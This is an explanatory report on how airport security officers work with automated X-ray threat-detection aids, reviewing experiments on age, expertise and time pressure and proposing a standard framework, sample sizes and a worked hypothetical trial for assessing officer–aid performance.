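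The study did find an interaction between time pressure and where people expected a weapon to be. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons were in one quarter of the image. The table shows the approximate hit rates implied by the published averages and differences.

| | Weapon in the usual quarter | Weapon elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds per image | 94% | 94% |
| Five seconds per image | 86% | 82% |

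When people had ten seconds to search, they found weapons equally well in more usual and less usual places, but with five seconds they did about 5 percentage points worse when the weapon was in a less usual place. The aid did not significantly change this pattern, but it never showed a location, so it could hardly have directed people to the right place.

In the experiment, the aid's effect on searching also depended on whether the image contained a weapon. As predicted, people with the aid responded sooner and uncovered less of the image before clearing a harmless bag. It is unclear how dangerous this habit was, because the aid missed only one weapon in each block of 60 images, too few to measure each person's omission errors reliably.

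Noise and distraction might also change how people use advice. In *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, Phillips and Madhavan had people screen luggage with and without a distracting second task, always with an aid that was 70% reliable. Because nobody worked without the aid, the study can show whether distraction changes how people use it, but not whether distraction changes how much it helps.

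### Age and the use of advice

Weaker searchers do not always gain the most from an aid. Riegelnig and Schwaninger found that older officers tended to have lower sensitivity without an aid, but in an experiment with an aid, older people benefited less than younger ones.

McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, gave 45 young and 45 elderly adults a simulated luggage task. Some worked alone and others used an aid with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 25% (a d′ of about 2.0). The aid improved sensitivity only among the younger participants.

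The two age groups rated the aid as equally reliable, so a lower opinion of it can't easily explain the difference. The researchers suggest that older participants used the aid's recommendations too little. Whether the recommendation appeared before or after the image made little difference in either age group.

A gain among younger participants but not older ones suggests an interaction, but establishing one requires directly comparing the two gains. The same four researchers later claimed an interaction in the title of a journal article, *Age and automation interact to influence performance of a simulated luggage screening* (Weigmann, McCarley and colleagues, 2006; the first author's name is usually spelled Wiegmann). Neither result shows that an airport should expect less from its older officers, who have training and experience that the experiment's participants were not required to have.

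### Why weakness makes advice hard to check

Most of these results involve the same difficulty. An aid helps most when the officer would otherwise miss the threat, but an officer who can't recognise a threat without the aid may also be unable to confirm that its alarm is correct.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an officer recognises a share R of threats without help and always accepts an alarm on a threat that he or she recognises. The officer also accepts a share T of the correct alarms on threats that he or she would otherwise have missed. The aid then raises detection by

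A(1 − R)T

An aid might mark 80% of knives and 80% of bare explosives. Suppose the officer recognises 90% of the knives and 30% of the explosives, and accepts a quarter of the alarms on threats he or she doesn't recognise.

| Per 100 threats | Knives | Bare explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the officer alone | 10 | 70 |
| Of those, marked by the aid | 8 | 56 |
| Extra threats detected with on-screen alarm resolution | 2 | 14 |
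| Marked by the aid but cleared by the officer | 6 | 42 |

Officers are weaker at detecting explosives than knives, and the aid adds more detections for explosives. But officers also dismiss far more of the aid's correct alarms for explosives. An airport might be satisfied with the aid if it looked only at the added detections, or think the aid was failing if it looked only at the dismissed correct alarms.

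If officers accepted more of the doubtful alarms, they would catch more explosives but also accept more false alarms. Looking at the object the aid has framed can help them tell the two apart. In the experiment with devices, marking images raised the share that officers reported by 18 to 28 percentage points for images with bombs, but by only 4 to 5 points for harmless ones. So even when officers would probably have missed a bomb by themselves, they could often see something suspicious once the aid had shown them where to look.

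Several earlier results fit this account. Airport officers dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, students gained more than officers in locating weapons. People comparing faces accepted more wrong answers when they had guessed than when they had felt certain.

The account could also explain why the hurried participants gained nothing from an aid that performed better than they did. The aid gave only a general warning, so they still had to search the whole image and had little time to check the advice.

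The effect of age fits the model less well. If older participants found the task harder, they had more to gain from the aid, and it should have helped them at least a little unless they accepted almost none of its extra detections. The model can describe the lack of benefit by setting T close to zero for older people, but it doesn't explain why they would ignore an aid they considered just as reliable as younger people did.

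In the study by Mendes and colleagues, extra views improved detection by about the same amount whether laptops were inside or outside the bags. This doesn't fit a simple rule that help is most useful where officers are weakest. But extra views differ from advice, which officers can reject, and a dense object may still have blocked the view from all five similar angles.

### Combinations that nobody seems to have tested

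At a checkpoint, individual, context and system factors all vary at once, but each experiment compared here covers at most two of these three groups.

| Study | Individual factor | Context factor | System factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | Expertise | – | Aid or no aid |
| McCarley and colleagues | Age | – | Aid or no aid, order of advice |
| Huegli and colleagues | – | Devices in trays or bags | Aid or no aid (trays only) |
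| Mendes and colleagues | – | Laptops outside or in bags | One view or five |
| *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* | – | Time limit, usual location of weapons | Aid or no aid |

Some experiments vary several factors but take them from only one or two of the groups. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* crossed the form of the alarm with the aid's reliability, both system factors. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, compared aids for searching with aids for deciding, at two levels of reliability and with different viewing times. Viewing time is a context factor, but the study left out differences between people. The 2018 experiments by Hättenschwiler and colleagues come closest to covering all the groups if the division of work counts as context, since officers' experience affected how much they gained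 from the aid.

Experience, time pressure and the aid's false alarm rate are worth testing together. A long queue might lead new officers to accept alarms they can't judge, but lead experienced officers, who have seen thousands of false alarms, to dismiss them. The queue would then seem to have no effect on average compliance, although it changed how both groups behaved.

The harm from a misplaced frame may depend on both the officer's skill and time pressure. A skilled officer may have enough time to dismiss the frame and search the rest of the bag in a quiet hour, but not in a busy one. Nobody appears to have tested this. Nor does anyone appear to have tested the combined effect of experience, working in a remote room and viewing only images that raise an alarm, although airports could plausibly introduce the last two together.

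Researchers have a practical reason to avoid such experiments. Suppose N officers are split equally between all the combinations, and their hit rates have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is 2σ/√N for the average effect of one factor, 4σ/√N for an interaction between two factors and 8σ/√N for an interaction between three. With 100 officers and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these are 3, 6 and 12 points. An effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so the experiment could reliably detect a three-way interaction only if it were well above 24 points.

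Measuring the same officers under several conditions makes the estimates more precise. Existing data may also help. Huegli and colleagues recorded that 51 of their officers had more than a year of experience and 47 had less, but did not include experience in their analysis. Splitting the two aided groups by experience would give a first indication of whether leaving devices in the bags hurt new officers' performance more than that of experienced officers. With only about 16 officers in each subgroup, this comparison could reveal a large difference but could not rule out a moderate one.

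## How could a standard framework guide assessment at a working checkpoint?

An experiment with 100 officers is too small to show how experience, queues and software interact. By the formula for three-way interactions, its standard error would be 12 percentage points, and cutting that to 3 would take 1,600 officers. The TSA employed about 55,000 officers in 2015 (Kudrick, Caggiano and Speed, 2015, *Human Factors within the Transportation Security Administration*), enough for a study of that size. But airports can combine their results only if they record the same things in the same way, so they need a standard framework.

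### The TSA's three categories

The TSA's Human Performance Branch, which studies how officers work with automated systems, presented such a framework at a human factors conference in 2018. In *Teaming with Technology at the TSA*, Dressel, Korbelak and colleagues (2018) proposed that the agency use it to assess what drives performance "in a consistent and standardized fashion". They sorted the factors into human, context and system categories, which correspond to the three groups introduced earlier.

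The panel's entry in the proceedings is two pages long. The public abstract names the categories and gives one or two examples of each, but it contains no measures, scoring rules or results, and no later paper by the four panellists appears to supply them. An outsider can use the categories as checklist headings but can't tell how the TSA meant to assess each one, or whether it ever did.

### What other frameworks let an assessor record

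Suppose an officer clears a bag even though the aid has correctly drawn a frame around an explosive. Passengers are waiting, and the aid has raised dozens of false alarms that morning. Several older and newer frameworks have headings for recording what went wrong.

A framework published online in 2008 covers cargo and passenger screening in air, rail and sea transport. It has five headings: the organisation, the operational environment, the individual officer, tasks and workload, and tools and technologies. Tasks and workload have their own heading, whereas workload would presumably fall under context in the TSA's categories. Separating workload from setting is useful because the two can have different effects. In the two-year comparison by Latscha and colleagues, moving officers to a remote room reduced misses much more than a moderate rise in workload increased them.

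The National Research Council's 1999 table sorts factors by inspection step as well as by type, so an assessor has to decide whether the failure occurred in presenting the bag, searching it, deciding about it or responding to the alarm. In the example, it occurred at the decision step, where the factors include passenger pressure, the officer's recent experience and knowledge of the items that typically cause false alarms.

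The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has a checklist for introducing new equipment and a list for reviewing incidents. The checklist, which opens ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025), covers changes to the officer's task, the balance of responsibility between officer and machine, controls, procedures, the workplace, training and, where possible, a trial. The incident list divides causes into job factors, individual factors, and organisation and management. It includes some causes that researchers rarely test in experiments, such as poorly maintained equipment and an inadequate response to earlier incidents.

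These frameworks classify the same cause differently. The National Research Council lists the false alarm rate as a property of the task, while under the TSA's categories it would most naturally be a property of the system. ICAO's incident list has no entry for it, so an assessor would have to choose between high workload and illogical equipment design. The TSA has also used different headings at different times. *Enhancing Human Performance at the Airport Security Checkpoint* (Kudrick and Speed, 2015), a presentation given three years before the panel, divided the checkpoint into seven elements, including the characteristics of the group of officers working together.

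None of these lists predicts a result. An assessor who ticks "passenger pressure" and "false alarms" learns that both might have contributed, but not which mattered more or how many threats the officers would catch without the queue.

### A framework that does predict

Brigantic, Perkins and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Human Behavior and Decision Errors in Security Screening Operations*, went further and calculated the probability of an error at each stage of screening. Their example was a fictional border post that checks for radioactive and nuclear material. They used HEART, a method from reliability engineering, which starts with a basic error probability P₀ for the task and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

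P = P₀ × [1 + (E₁ − 1)w₁] × [1 + (E₂ − 1)w₂] × …

E is the largest factor by which a condition could multiply the error probability, and w is the assessor's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies.

Suppose officers normally clear 5% of correct alarms by mistake. Time pressure could multiply this error rate by up to 11, but the assessor thinks a tenth of the full effect applies, which doubles the rate to 10%. Poor training could multiply it by up to 3, and the assessor thinks half of that effect applies, which doubles the rate again to 20%. If a second assessor thought a fifth of the time-pressure effect applied, the predicted error rate would be 30%.

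The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on the assessors' judgements. Brigantic and colleagues used assumed conditions, so their example shows how the calculation works but not whether the answer is right. The formula also assumes that time pressure multiplies errors by the same amount for trained and untrained officers. An assessment would have to test whether that holds at a checkpoint.

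| Framework | What an assessor can record | Does it predict results? |
|---|---|---|
| TSA panel, 2018 | Human, context and system factors | Not in its public form |
| Five-part framework, 2008 | Organisation, environment, individual, workload, tools | No |
| National Research Council, 1999 | Factors in the task, operator, machine and environment at each step of the inspection | No |
| ICAO, 2025 | Changes to plan for, and possible causes of an incident | No |
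| Brigantic and colleagues | The strength of each condition that promotes errors | Yes, but from assumed inputs |

A sensible course is to use one of the lists to decide what to record, and to make predictions only after collecting enough results to estimate the effects.

### What a usable assessment needs

A standard framework first needs a fixed set of factors with written definitions, so that two assessors would classify the same event the same way. The set should be short enough for a busy airport to complete. The factors below are a possible minimum, chosen because earlier experiments or field data link most of them to performance.

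| Category | Factor | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Skill without the aid | Hit and false alarm rates on a standard image test, for each kind of threat |
| Individual | Experience | Months of work at the screen |
| Context | Workload | Images per minute |
| Context | Setting | Checkpoint or remote room, and number of passengers waiting |
| Context | Time at the screen | Minutes since the last break |
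| Context | Rule for alarms | On-screen alarm resolution, automated decision or alarm-only viewing |
| System | Accuracy of the aid | Hit and false alarm rates on a fixed set of images |
| System | Presentation | Frame, written label or general warning, in two or three dimensions |

Each factor also needs a measure, and poor measures can confuse the causes they are meant to separate. Barrientos, Kudrick and colleagues (2018) list measures that the US Department of Homeland Security could use to test automated equipment in *HSI T&E Methods and Metrics for Assessing User-Automation Interaction*. (HSI T&E stands for human systems integration test and evaluation.) To measure the automation's reliability, they suggest ratings of trust and the extent to which people rely on the system too much or stop using it. These measures show how users react to the equipment rather than how reliable it is.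 If officers ignored a good aid, an airport using these measures could conclude that the software was bad.

Other items on their list fill gaps. One is the time people take to move from passive monitoring to active work, and the errors they make during the switch. Another is the number of mismatches between authority and responsibility, such as when an officer must answer for a missed bomb but has no power to stop a bag that the aid has released.

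Barrientos and colleagues also sketch an experiment that crosses the division of work, the user's experience and the demands of the task, giving 12 combinations. This study would cover all three of the TSA's categories. But it would measure the time people spend in different modes of thinking, and an airport would also need to know how many threats they found.

The framework therefore also needs common outcome measures. An airport should report the officers' hit rate separately for threats that the aid marked and threats that it missed, along with the false alarm rate, the time per image and the number of searches. From these it can calculate whichever sensitivity measure it prefers. A single combined score is less useful because it can stay level while detection falls, if another component improves enough to offset the decline. In 2005 a report in the *Aviation Security* series by the Government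 Accountability Office (GAO) found that the TSA had created overall performance indexes for passenger and baggage screening without setting targets for their components.

In 1999, the National Research Council criticized the Federal Aviation Administration, then responsible for airport security, for certifying only the equipment. Once the equipment was installed, officer and machine together sometimes performed well below the machine alone. The council recommended testing the two together against set rates of detection, false alarms and throughput. Those tests would show whether the combination is good enough, but to learn how much the aid contributes, an airport also needs a baseline from the same officers working without it.

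Finally, the airport has to repeat the assessment after each software update. An update can change the aid's threshold, the objects that cause false alarms and the threats that it misses, in which case the earlier results no longer apply. The airport can first run the new version on its stored test images, which takes no officers' time, and repeat the officer trials if the alarms have changed noticeably.

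### What each kind of test can show

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator test | Hit and false alarm rates for any kind of threat, with and without the aid | How officers act with real passengers waiting |
| Threat image projection | Each officer's hit rate during normal work | False alarm rates, or whether the search table finds the threat |
| Covert test | Whether a physical item gets through the whole checkpoint | Precise rates, unless the airport runs hundreds of tests |
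| Field observation and interviews | Which procedures officers skip or adapt, and why | How many threats officers miss |

Simulators give the assessor the most control. In the two-hour test of 187 US officers that Kudrick and Speed describe, researchers set up a simulator at the checkpoints of six airports, with the same monitors that officers used at work. Its 1,000 images included 99 bags with a threat and the same 99 bags without one. An officer who reports both versions of a cluttered bag may be reacting to the clutter rather than the threat. The officers made 87,438 judgements, and the simulator recorded every action while cameras tracked their eye movements. Unlike at a working checkpoint, however, about one bag in ten contained a threat, no passengers were waiting, and everyone knew it was a test.

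Officers see projected threats during their normal work, and the system can collect thousands of responses at little extra cost. These responses measure only the decision at the screen. The method also has the weaknesses described earlier, including unrealistic images and, on some systems, an aid that cannot respond to the projected threats.

Covert tests measure more of the process, but what they measure depends on who runs them. The TSA began to merge its two testing programmes in July 2018, but separate offices were still running them when GAO reported in 2019. The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the equipment, while Security Operations tested only whether officers followed procedures. If a tester carried a bomb that the aid couldn't detect, and the officer followed every rule but missed it, Inspection would have found a weakness in the system,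 but Security Operations might find no fault with the officer. A pass rate from one programme therefore can't serve as a baseline for the other.

The assessor also needs to record why each test succeeded or failed. GAO recommended in 2008 that the TSA document the causes of failed tests, and the National Research Council had suggested analysing correct decisions in the same way. Without records of the passed tests, an assessor could mistake a common condition for a cause of failure. For example, if officers had a queue in 60% of the tests they failed and also in 60% of the tests they passed, there is no sign that the queue made any difference.

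Field observation can explain results that the other methods only measure. Kudrick and Speed describe an evaluation in which TSA staff interviewed more than 450 officers at six of the largest US airports. Groups of about five officers of the same rank spent 75 minutes listing how officers in one checkpoint job depart from procedure, and why. The team kept names and airports anonymous to encourage honesty. Officers can report only the departures they notice and are willing to admit, so an assessor should also watch some shifts. Neither interviews nor observation can give a hit rate, because nobody knows which passengers' bags contain a threat.

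Using several methods helps locate a problem. If officers find 90% of bombs in the simulator but only 60% in covert tests with similar items, the assessor should look at what the simulator leaves out, such as the queue, the search table and the low expectation of finding anything.

### How many trials are enough?

An airport that tests too few threats can mistake chance for a change in performance. To estimate a hit rate p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, it needs about

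n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

independent threat trials. For a hit rate of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 246.

Trials are not independent when they come from the same officers. An officer who misses one knife is more likely than average to miss the next, so ten trials with one officer reveal less about the workforce than one trial with each of ten officers. If each officer completes m trials, the airport has to multiply n by

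1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from stable differences between officers. In the four-month field study by Buser and colleagues, that share was about 10%. The table uses this value as a rough guide.

| Threat trials per officer | Officers needed | Total threat trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 69 | 345 |
| 12 | 44 | 528 |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 |

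If an airport wants to generalise to officers it hasn't tested, testing fewer than about 25 officers would not achieve the 5-point margin, however many trials it ran. A small airport that tests all its officers mostly avoids this problem, but its results then describe only its present staff.

The images also need to vary. Software normally gives the same answer each time it analyses the same image, so testing 50 officers on the same 12 bombs would measure the aid's hit rate for only those 12 bombs.

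### A hypothetical airport considers alarm-only viewing

The airport in this example and all of its results are invented. Its officers work in remote rooms with an explosives detection system and a prohibited-item detection system. They see every image and may cancel alarms. The managers want officers to see only the images with an alarm. They decide in advance to accept the change if it reduces detections by at most two per 100 threats.

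Setting the limit first stops managers from choosing one that fits the results. ICAO recommends a trial before a similar change in hold baggage screening, because the officer's job may change substantially.

The airport scans 600 different bags, each containing a gun, a knife, a bare explosive or a part of a gun, with 150 bags of each kind. It runs the images through the software and recruits 50 officers at random. Each officer judges one set of images with the aid's frames hidden and another with the frames visible, in random order. Both sets contain 12 threats among 400 images, a prevalence of 3%. One officer sees each threat image without frames, and a different officer sees it with them. At 200 images an hour, the trial takes 200 hours of officers' time.

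| | Threats | Reported without frames | Reported with frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the aid | 480 | 336 (70%) | 408 (85%) |
| Not marked by the aid | 120 | 54 (45%) | 48 (40%) |
| All threats | 600 | 390 (65%) | 456 (76%) |

The frames raise detection by 11 percentage points. Officers find slightly fewer of the unmarked threats when they have the aid, but with only 120 such threats, that difference could easily be due to chance.

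Under alarm-only viewing, officers would never see the 120 unmarked threats. If they treated the marked ones as before, they would detect 408 of the 600, or 68%. That is 3 percentage points higher than detection with no aid, but 8 points lower than under present practice. Present practice is the relevant baseline because the airport already has the aid.

The loss is the 48 threats that only the officers found. The 95% interval, which allows for repeated trials by the same officers, runs from about 5 to 11 points, so even its lower end is above the managers' limit.

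The average also hides a large difference between the kinds of threat:

| Kind of threat | Found only by officers, out of 150 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 2 | 1 |
| Knives | 6 | 4 |
| Bare explosives | 10 | 7 |
| Gun parts | 30 | 20 |

Managers who tested only complete guns would have approved the change.

This calculation may be unfair to alarm-only viewing, because officers with fewer images have more time for each. The airport therefore runs a second trial in which the same number of officers see only the marked images, and they accept 90% of the correct alarms instead of 85%. That gives a detection rate of 72%, 4 points below present practice. But the two rates were measured separately, and the margin of error on their difference is about 5 points, so the true loss could be zero or as much as 9 points. Even with independent trials, narrowing the margin to 2 points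 would take about 3,700 threats for each arrangement.

The first trial gave a more precise result with fewer threats because it counted, image by image, what officers contributed beyond the aid, whereas the second has to detect a small change in behaviour. An airport with a limited budget should run the first kind of trial first, and may find that it doesn't need the second.

Based on these results, the airport should keep showing officers every image and ask the supplier to improve the software's detection of gun parts. When an update arrives, staff can run the same 600 images through it. If the new version marks 24 of the 30 gun parts that only officers had found, and nothing else changes, the estimated loss falls from 8 points to 4. The supplier must not receive the test images, because developers could train the software on them and improve its score without improving detection in general.

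Assessment would continue after approval. ICAO warns that people have to step in when an automated system fails and need to maintain skills they don't use every day. Officers who had seen only marked images for a year might be slow or careless when a fault forced them to inspect every bag. The airport could send officers a random few per cent of unmarked images, with test images among them, to keep them in practice and continue measuring what they find. It should also rehearse a software failure and record how long officers take to adjust and what they miss.

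### Can assessment work in secret?

Airports have a good reason to keep some results secret, since a smuggler who saw the table in the example would know to carry gun parts. The Department of Homeland Security classified the detection rates from the TSA's covert tests, and GAO left them out of the public version of its 2019 report. Kudrick and Greene, in *Human Factors Engineering at the Transportation Security Administration*, also say that security restrictions prevent them from describing many of the team's activities.

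An authority can still publish its methods, including its definitions, the number of trials and how it chose its officers, without revealing which weapons get through. Mendes and colleagues withheld their detection scores but published whether the differences between the groups were significant. Authorities can also share full results with one another, and auditors with security clearance can check them, as GAO did. This only partly solves the problem, because independent researchers often need the withheld numbers to test an official conclusion. The public would have to trust the auditors on how many threats officers detect.

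### Is it worth the cost?

Testing takes officers away from the lanes. In a 2016 audit from GAO's *Aviation Security* series, staff at eight of ten US airports said they sometimes struggled to complete even the required training because they had to keep the checkpoints running. Equipment tests can also cause delays. GAO asked the TSA to document how long its tests of screening technology took, what they cost and what delayed them.

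However, the hypothetical trial would take only 200 hours of officers' time, which is five weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over 50 officers. Preparing 600 bags with realistic threats would probably cost more, but a national authority could prepare them once for many airports. Small airports could each contribute a few officers to a shared trial.

Airports can also make better use of data they already collect. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading left gaps in the TSA's records of how well X-ray operators performed, and the agency had not analysed the results nationally. Fixing this would cost money but take little of the officers' time.

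### Do people behave differently when someone is watching?

Officers in a simulator know that they are being tested and may search more carefully than usual. Covert tests should avoid this, but according to GAO's 2019 report, TSA testers first notify the airport's security director and the local police. If word reaches the officers, the results will overstate how well they usually perform.

According to GAO, an independent contractor's tests indicated that one of the TSA's own covert testing programmes had probably overstated officers' performance, and the TSA was still looking for the cause. The agency later had airport staff and headquarters staff run the same tests and compared their results. GAO's calculations for this comparison covered 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year. Repeating some tests with outsiders is a good check for any airport, because a gap between the two sets of results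 shows that there is a problem even if its cause is not yet known.

The extra effort officers make when watched distorts a comparison of two arrangements less than an estimate of a single hit rate. If being watched raises detection by 5 points both with and without the aid, the measured difference between the two is still correct. But observation could affect the two unequally. An officer who normally relies on the aid when it marks nothing might search those images properly during a test, which would hide the habit the airport wanted to measure. Long-term records from projected threats can help, since few officers can keep up the extra effort for months.

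### How much should airports standardise?

Checkpoints differ in ways that a common list may not capture. Buser and colleagues found a large gap in covert-test results between two checkpoints. The officer, the item and the machine did not account for the gap, so something unrecorded about the checkpoints mattered. Kudrick and colleagues caution that research findings don't always carry over to a particular workplace, and the same applies to findings from another airport.

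A standard can also become outdated as screening procedures change, and the staff GAO interviewed in 2016 described frequent changes. If an airport changes its bag-search rule halfway through a trial, the before-and-after comparison will mix the effect of the new rule with that of the aid. Assessors should record the date of every such change and, where possible, test screening with and without the aid during the same weeks.

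These problems justify standardising less, but not letting every airport design its own assessment. Assessors can only detect unexplained differences between checkpoints if both use the same measures. A short common core with room for local additions would keep results comparable and still let an assessor record, for example, glare on a screen beside a window. If several airports report the same local problem, the authority can add it to the core at the next revision. It should keep the old measures alongside the new one for a while, or a change in the form could be mistaken for a change in the officers' performance.
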